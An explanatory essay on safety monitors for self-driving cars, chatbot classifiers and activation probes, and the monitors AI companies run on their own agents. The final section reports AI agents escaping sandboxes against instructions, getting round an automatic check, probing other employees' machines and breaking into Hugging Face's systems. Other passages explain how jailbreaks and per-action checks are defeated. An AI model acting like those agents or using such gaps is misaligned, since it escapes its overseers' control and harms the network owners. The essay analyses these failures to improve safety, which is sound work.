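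Even a clean record over the required distance is limited evidence of safety. A car that kills someone once in a million hours on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours without a death. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower target of 275 million miles without a death, for 95 per cent confidence that a car's fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in August 2026 that it had passed 200 million miles, but it had retrained its software repeatedly over that distance.

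Simulation doesn't solve this problem either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that very accurately predicts the accident rate of the current driving software, then a new version that occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't get confused too, the simulator won't predict the resulting accidents, however accurate it was for the old version.

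A proof about following distances avoids this problem because it also covers any unusual movements the new version makes. The remaining question is whether the monitor can correctly locate the other cars.

### The doer and the checker

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, uses the name *doer/checker* for designs like Simplex and the aviation standard. The doer is a complicated planner, and the checker is a simple program that can veto its plans. The doer may fail as long as engineers build the checker to the higher safety standard. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) write that they think the algorithms that provide high-level autonomy will remain hard to certify. They think it is more promising to design the vehicle so that existing software safety methods can handle the safety-critical part.

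Those methods are expensive, so the checker has to be small. According to Jackson and colleagues, NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software. A full proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an example of the division, since it has a complex main controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

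To test whether the car stays safe when the doer fails, engineers can imagine that the doer wants to cause an accident and knows every detail of the design. If it could succeed, safety depends on the doer as well as the checker, and they must build both to the same high standard. A design can fail this test if it lets the doer override the checker, because a faulty doer could then overrule any refusal. Engineers may be tempted to add an override when a simple checker with wide margins keeps the car out of an alley that the more sophisticated doer has judged it can fit through.

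A checker can also fail the test without any override, if it gets its information from the doer. RSS needs the speed and distance of the car in front. If the doer's cameras and neural networks provide these, a malicious doer can defeat the checker by leaving a car off the list of those it reports.

### A checker with the same blind spots

The networks in a real, non-malicious doer still overlook things. If they fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side across the road, the planner proposes to drive on because its data show an empty lane. RSS uses the same data, so it approves the plan and the car hits the lorry, even though RSS's arithmetic is correct.

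Jackson and colleagues consider this the central weakness of the Simplex approach in cars. Simplex assumes that the controller is the hardest part to trust, but in a self-driving car that is *perception*, the step that turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Engineers cannot verify the networks that do this, partly because there is no precise statement of what they should output. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use machine learning for perception.

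Upgrades make this dependence a bigger problem. If a new version of the perception network misses different objects, the miss rate of the whole monitor changes even though the rule is the same. The new network might also be slower. If the response time in the earlier example rose from 0.5 seconds to one second, the safe gap would grow from 83 metres to 111, and the proof would no longer hold for a monitor that still enforced 83.

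Jackson and colleagues came to think that giving the monitor a small, separate perception system would not work, though the idea attracted them at first. They want a monitor to be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (few false alarms) and *sensitive* (few misses across a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be all three.

Snow makes a simple distance monitor hard to design. Such a monitor might brake when more than 10 per cent of its LiDAR reflections come from within some critical distance, but it would not brake for a motorcycle that takes up less than 10 per cent of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but then snowflakes would stop the car on an empty road. Software that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would probably be too complicated to verify.

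By this measure, ordinary automatic emergency braking is tolerant but not very sensitive, because it may act too late to prevent the crash. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception, but that also makes it unlikely that engineers can verify it. Jackson and colleagues still think such monitors are useful, but not sufficient to ensure safety.

### Giving the checker its own view

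Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated sensing errors. They propose that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object, for example one with cameras and another with a different kind of sensor. Developers can test each subsystem against recorded drives, and the paper claims that about 100,000 hours would be enough to support the one-in-a-billion target.

The saving comes from multiplying the two subsystems' failure rates. Suppose each subsystem misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if one per cent of the first subsystem's misses have a cause that also makes the second fail, such as heavy snow, both fail together once in three million hours, which is 300 times as often. The saving therefore depends on how independent the subsystems are, which can't be determined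 by testing each one alone.

Upgrading the planner can also affect the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the car's actions may change what its sensors see, and they suggest altering the recorded data to compensate. That may work for small changes, but a planner that begins to drive in fog, or much closer to lorries, would give the sensors views that the old recordings barely contain.

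Different sensors do fail in different conditions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for combining cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, with LiDAR, which captures the shape of the surroundings, and radar, which works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The extra hardware makes each car more expensive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves worry that the cost of sensors and computers could keep self-driving cars from ever being mass-produced.

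A checker can also use the same sensors but interpret their data more simply. According to the University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, neural networks for object detection usually detect and identify an object in a single step, so confusion about what it is can make the car miss it altogether. A safety system has to know that an obstacle is ahead, but often doesn't need to know what it is. In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), Bansal, Yu and colleagues, including Lui Sha of the Simplex design, apply this idea by adding a separate, verifiable safety layer beside the neural driving software.

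The drawback is that a detector that doesn't classify objects cannot distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock. A car relying on it would brake unnecessarily, like the Boston cars that stopped for seagulls.

Another option is to check the main perception system for errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) builds on an earlier design in which RSS checked the plan while a second monitor checked perception against a map of occupied and free space. The newer version is meant to be lighter, and combines checks on the sensors with checks on whether the perceived objects are plausible. The paper reports that these checks catch the most relevant errors with few false alarms, but it leaves open what the car should do after an error is detected.

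If the car detects an object ahead but doesn't know its speed, the simplest response is to assume the worst. RSS can treat the object as stationary and require 139 metres instead of 83. This is safe in theory, but Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty motorway clearly unacceptable, and they are also critical of handing control to a passenger whose attention has drifted. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore tests how much its perception monitor interrupts driving as well as how much safety it adds, since a good monitor should make the car safer without making it less available.

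### Making the driver prove its case

Jackson and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the untrusted driving software has to supply evidence that its plan is safe. To continue along a lane, for example, it selects a set of LiDAR readings and sends them to the monitor as a *certificate*. Each reading shows that a laser beam hit nothing before the point where it was reflected. If the readings cover the path ahead densely enough, they rule out any obstacle above a certain size. The LiDAR unit digitally signs every reading, so the driving software can't invent one.

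How closely the beams must be spaced depends on the distance to the obstacle. At 139 metres, beams 0.2 degrees apart leave gaps of about half a metre, so a stationary obstacle narrower than that could go undetected.

In snow, the driving software has the difficult task of finding LiDAR beams that got past the snowflakes. The monitor only checks the signatures and coverage, so it needs no snow filter. Jackson and colleagues built the system on a race car and formally verified the LiDAR checker. They also designed certificates for staying in lane, but had not yet verified them.

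With this method, engineers no longer have to trust the neural networks, though they must still trust the sensors, brakes and steering. RSS in its basic form checks only how the car moves, so a new planner doesn't have to be designed around it. A certificate checker, however, can stay the same only if each new driving model keeps producing certificates in the agreed form. If an upgraded model gets worse at that, the car will keep stopping on clear roads. Certificates of this kind would also still need rules about how other people may move, because a lane being empty now doesn't show that a cyclist on the pavement will stay there.

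### The safety layers that Waymo and NVIDIA describe

Companies now use neural networks for most of the driving, and some describe a separate layer that checks the networks. These descriptions come from companies that sell the cars, the rides or the chips.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Waymo trains smaller copies of this model to run on board, where a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies each path. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained that this check is needed because even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car on the road can't hit refresh.

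By August 2026 Waymo described the layer as both independent and "AI-based". It checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. This makes it more complex than the simple checker the doer/checker design calls for. A learned checker may notice dangers that no formula covers, but it is much harder to verify, and Waymo has to support it with tests rather than the kind of proof RSS could offer.

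The 2025 description also gives some reason to doubt how independent the layer is. The large model outputs both trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and Waymo says the model's list of objects makes safety checks possible while the car is driving. If the checker relies on these outputs, it could miss any object that the model misses. The simulator and automated critic that Waymo uses to evaluate new versions of the driver are also derived from this model, so testing might miss the same blind spots.

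NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes a design closer to the original division. Its DRIVE AV software pairs a neural network that drives directly from sensor data with a safety-certified stack that has its own perception and planning. The neural network runs a model called Alpamayo. NVIDIA calls the second stack "classical" and supplies both for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A text republished by Self Driving Cars 360 describes the safety functions as deterministic and rule-based, and lists automatic emergency braking among them. According to the labels on a diagram in NVIDIA's brief on its safety system, the car follows either a validated plan from the neural network or a fallback plan.

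Separate perception software answers part of the objection by Jackson and colleagues, but it doesn't help if both stacks use the same dirty camera. NVIDIA accordingly claims redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. Certification shows that the developers followed a demanding process, but it doesn't measure how often both stacks miss the same object, which is the figure one would need.

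Both companies expect to keep improving the driving model. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of finding poor driving in its records, generating better alternatives, retraining the driver and releasing it. Waymo doesn't say in either document whether the validation layer stays fixed during this cycle, and NVIDIA doesn't say on its DRIVE AV product page whether its classical stack does. Waymo's claim of more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers applies to the whole vehicle, so it can't show what the validation layer contributes or whether the layer's miss rate changed between versions.

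Waymo says that before a release it tests the improved driver in simulation, has the critic check the results, and deploys the new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. The separate layer may make each new version safer, but Waymo still retests the driver every time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped a formal rule would make that retesting unnecessary for planning.

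## Classifiers around chatbots: separate filters and probes inside the model

Chatbot monitors can't rely on a formula like the one for safe following distance, because no formula separates a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a nerve agent. Companies instead use other AI models, called *classifiers*, to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The system intervenes when the score reaches a threshold.

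Companies also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request that get the model to answer anyway. Safety teams worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on nearly every question in a field, because an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

### From a list of rules to a filter

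Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes their specification, a *constitution* that lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions.

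A language model with no training to refuse then writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and add ordinary harmless questions. They use the collection to *fine-tune* (further train) two existing language models.

One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each *token* (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate is too high, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read the text as it appears, though the system cannot take back words it has already shown.

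Both classifiers read only text, so they would also run with a different chatbot. The constitution and the examples are even easier to reuse. The examples can train other kinds of classifier, and if a new danger appears, the developers can add a category to the constitution and generate new examples.

### The first tests and the first bill

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's 2025 summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 of them took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

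Sharma and colleagues traced one report that initially looked like a success to a software error. The output classifier had detected the harm, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power, so the researchers trained classifiers that needed less and tested them with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but increased the computing power used by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

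In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a version of Claude guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to beat than a real product because an automatic grader told people at once how well they had done, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

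Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that these classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked in the public challenge, and that Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms, so it could not guarantee the same robustness. Developers need to re-validate a monitor when they change it, as well as when they upgrade the system it guards.

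### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second generation of classifiers. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question, so the researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. In tests, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious failures per query, but it cost 50 per cent more to run.

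To bring the cost down, they put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and *escalates* the suspicious ones to the expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. The total cost is

cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the expensive check.

Suppose the first check runs on all traffic and uses 2 per cent as much computing power as the chatbot. It escalates 5 per cent of traffic to a second check, which uses 40 per cent. Together they use 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 per cent, a tenth of what the second check would use if it ran on everything.

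A false alarm by the lightweight first check now uses a little computing power but doesn't annoy the user, so developers can make that check very sensitive. Its misses are more serious, because those exchanges never reach the more compute-intensive second check. If the first check escalates 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90 per cent of what it receives, together they catch only 85.5 per cent.

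In Anthropic's first system of this kind, a small classifier checked all traffic and escalated about 10 per cent of it to a classifier about three times as large. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the computing the two used. To save much more, the researchers needed a first check that used far less computing.

### Reading the chatbot's internal states

A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses the chatbot's own *activations*, the thousands of numbers it calculates for each token on the way to choosing the next one. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the chatbot has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion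 parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), had suggested that probes could work. A probe detected requests for help with biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer as a classifier worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. These results could be too favourable to the probes, because nobody had yet tried to defeat these monitors directly. The researchers generated most of the harmful test prompts automatically, and the rest came from people attacking other classifiers on other versions of Claude.

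For the newer system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed how the probe is trained. They average its score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Some harmful answers begin harmlessly, but the label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange, so a simple training method would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening too. Their method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe doesn't learn to flag the opening.

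On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier tests, the probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than combining two text classifiers.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5 per cent of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe, which is tied to one particular model, and 45 per cent on the classifier.

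Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini chatbot to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because a few harmful lines have little effect on an average over a long document. A probe that takes the highest score instead of the average did better. A good probe that passed its uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to a language model made fewer errors than either alone. An upgrade that lets a chatbot accept much longer documents could expose the same weakness, even if the probe still fitted the new model's activations.

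### What the second generation achieved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested four systems. They counted a jailbreak as a serious failure if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Guarded model | Cost (oldest design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
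| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap, then expensive text classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The headline claim of a 40-fold reduction in computing compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which needs the most computing of the four. Compared with the oldest design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the computing that Claude Opus 4 needs, which is little enough to run it on all traffic.

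The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38 per cent reported for the first generation and calls this an 87 per cent drop. The drop is only about a third if measured from the table's figure for the older design, 0.073 per cent. The final system uses much less compute than the others, but both of the intermediate systems refused fewer requests.

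Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a good result, but there were too few failures to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were as weak as the oldest one, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries, but would still have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, that chance would be nearly half.

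A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that exist. No participant had found a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### A probe after an upgrade

A filter that reads only text can run in front of any chatbot, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. If a new model has a different number of activations per token, the old weights can't be applied. If the number hasn't changed, the probe will still produce scores, but they may no longer indicate what it was trained to detect.

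Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training linear probes on two small open models, changing the models, and running the same probes again. Duan trained the probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests a model should refuse. Duan measured them by *AUC*, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful prompt) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

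Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely did little damage to the probes. Their AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases for any type of compression, and never below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Fine-tuning did far more damage, lowering the AUC by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and leaving it below 0.70 in about 14 per cent. Probes for personal data degraded most, and probes for requests the model should refuse degraded least.

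The changed models usually still contained the information, and new probes trained on them recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. It involves running the same prompts through the old and new models, calculating a conversion from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the converted activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost performance.

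Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can sharply change a probe's false-alarm rate while barely changing its AUC. They studied 16 updates that developers had released. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts before the update, then left both probe and threshold unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any test.

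An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow the same curve around 4. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of the harmless prompts. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

| Effect of the update on every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
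|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |

The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does. But the scores have shifted and the threshold has not, so the probe either flags fifteen times as many harmless prompts or misses five times as many harmful ones.

When the probe is a light check in front of one that needs much more computing, users might not notice the rise in false alarms. With the figures from the earlier example, an escalation rate of 15 per cent instead of 1 per cent would increase the computing used by the two checks from 2.4 to 8 per cent of the chatbot's own. The downward shift is more dangerous, because more harmful requests get through while the system uses less computing and becomes less intrusive.

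The developer can easily reset the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and picking the score that 1 per cent of them exceed. Shire and Kim report that this restored the false-alarm rate in all nine tests where they tried it on released updates. Duan's conversion restored the rate less reliably, and one common form of it left the rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When the highest-scoring harmful prompts made up 1 per cent of the set, the new threshold caught fewer than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

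Some changes to a model barely affect a probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different character. New probes trained on these versions pointed only about 14 degrees away from the original probe. That is encouraging, but Shire and Kim cite other work in which such angles poorly predicted whether an old probe still worked. Hardware settings matter even less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changes in numerical precision and in the number of requests processed together altered fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts.

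A probe is least likely to keep working when developers also use it to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a fixed probe's score is part of the training objective, the model's activations shift until the probe no longer detects harmful content. A probe retrained along with the model could still find this content, but its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, so the original probe would be useless on such a model. A monitor that is also a training target loses much of its independence, even if its own code and weights never change.

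Researchers are trying to build probes that can be moved between models. One approach describes each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference prompts, because these similarities are easier to compare across models than raw activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used this method to move a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The probe reached an AUC of 0.948, against 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one worked hardly better than guessing, though even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682. Both models belong to the same family, so this is closer to a test of an upgrade than of a switch to another company's model.

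### Text filters and rules that can change

Duan notes that guard models that read only text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are easier to reuse than probes but have no access to what happens inside the chatbot before it answers. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to classify both prompts and responses. Anyone can use it with a new chatbot without retraining the guard.

A text filter's miss rate can still change after an upgrade because, as Terrosi and colleagues explained for cars, the new system may produce a different mix of hazards. A more capable chatbot could also weaken the filter's protection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that getting round the older filters made Claude Opus 4 much less competent. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 with one method and 32 with another. This loss of ability provided part of the protection. A stronger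 model might lose less ability under the same conditions and give more useful answers past the same filter, so a text filter also needs new tests after an upgrade.

Llama Guard and the Constitutional Classifiers learn their rules from examples, so new rules usually require new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that instead take a written policy along with each text, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict with an explanation. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy. For example, a gaming forum could start flagging posts about cheating the same day, without collecting examples.

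| Monitor | If the chatbot changes | If the rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, such as Llama Guard | Test again | Train again |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Test again | Edit the policy and test again |
| Activation probe | Reset the threshold or train again, then test | Train again |

Despite this flexibility, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of total computing power. To save time and computing power in areas such as biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, as in Anthropic's two-stage design.

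Safety Reasoner is part of the safeguards for GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2, so one approach covers very different products. OpenAI often launches a new model with stricter policies and changes them as it learns about the risks in use. This resembles Manheim's dynamic safety envelope, in which the machinery stays the same while people revise the limits. OpenAI's account does not compare the tool's misses before and after an upgrade, so it supports the claim that the tool can be reused, but not that it stays as accurate.

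### Which filters have outlasted a model

Anthropic's four-system comparison is close to a record of how filters perform across model versions, but the filters changed along with the models. The exchange classifier comes closest to reuse, because the researchers found that their standard input classifiers could already do its job and used one without special training. It guarded Claude Opus 4, whereas the older design had guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The same kind of text classifier therefore worked with a newer and larger model, though it was also reading different text.

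Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think the difference between the guarded models hardly affects their comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, a good text filter should work almost as well after the guarded model is upgraded. But their comparison never changes only the guarded model, so it cannot show whether any filter's miss rate stayed the same.

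The researchers developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the final system uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the probe did not carry over unchanged.

In its newer releases, Anthropic has varied the safeguards while keeping the model the same. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

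The filters also differ between models sold at the same time. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's release, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model's classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes Opus 5's cyber safeguards as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier, with rules that now allow users to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. The basic design therefore seems to have carried over from Sonnet 4.5, while the rules have changed. It isn't clear how much of the 85 per cent difference comes from those rules rather than from different thresholds or requests, so the false-alarm rate of one model's filter is weak evidence of the other's.

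## Monitors that AI companies run on their own agents

The filters around a chatbot check one exchange at a time, but an agent that writes and runs software for hours takes thousands of actions. AI companies use such agents in their own research, on their own computers, and monitor them too. In 2026, these monitors had to work on models that behaved differently from earlier ones.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

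OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and some OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring. Agents work in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the sandbox's limits, but the new one often kept looking for a way out.

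In one test, the model was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the sandbox's restrictions.

This comes close to an unplanned test of the reuse claim. Apparently the same kind of sandbox had held against older models but failed against a newer one. A rule that blocks public internet access is as simple as Lu says, but the software that enforces it can have flaws, and a more persistent agent is more likely to find them.

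In another case, the model got around an automatic check that had blocked one of its actions. Many controls on AI assistants check each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that this is not enough for a model that works for days, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

Suppose a company gives an agent £1,000 to spend on office supplies and blocks any single purchase above £100. An agent that makes thirty purchases of £50 passes the check every time and spends £1,500. A monitor that keeps a running total would stop it after the twentieth purchase. Shields that assess the risk of each action separately have the same weakness as the per-purchase limit. Purchases are easy to add up, but OpenAI wanted to follow the intent behind a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of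 actions an agent takes on a task, and no formula can track intent.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so is not entirely neutral.

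OpenAI also made other changes at the same time: it turned the failures into new tests, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, which helped keep its behaviour within bounds.

### What the first replay showed

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

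Some of the misses would still worry the owner of a computer network. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine. This did no harm because the command timed out before it took effect, so "low severity" seems to describe what happened more than what could have happened.

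OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a miss rate. It also notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an alert could therefore mean that the monitor missed something or that the model did nothing wrong. The quiet weeks afterwards are also hard to interpret, because the retraining may have contributed to them as much as the monitor did.

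### A monitor that nobody had switched on

Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their sandbox while trying to solve an internal cybersecurity test. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, carried out some of it. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for the test so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

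The monitors for *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, were not active during these tests. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring in place by the time of OpenAI's report would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. He objects to citing the incident as proof that monitoring doesn't work, because this monitoring was not running.

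He is right about that, but a company can fail at monitoring by leaving its monitor off as well as by building a bad one. OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that block actions, since they would have distorted the measurement. But a monitor that only alerts people doesn't limit what the model can do, so OpenAI could probably have left one on, unless knowing about it would have changed the models' behavior.

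### The system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a much larger system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers use little computing power and pass suspicious cases to later layers that use more. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) gives a detailed account in Spanish.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI has made them very sensitive and accepts the false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag.

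OpenAI could also use this sample to estimate how many harmful cases the probes miss. If the next layer found three in the sample, there would be about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. OpenAI could repeat the count after an upgrade to see whether the probes had got worse, without building a new set of test cases. But the count would include only harm that the next layer recognises. It would also leave out some of the most important traffic. According to NDTV Profit, the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to layer 1.

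In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and *chain of thought*, the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. The model checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. On traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

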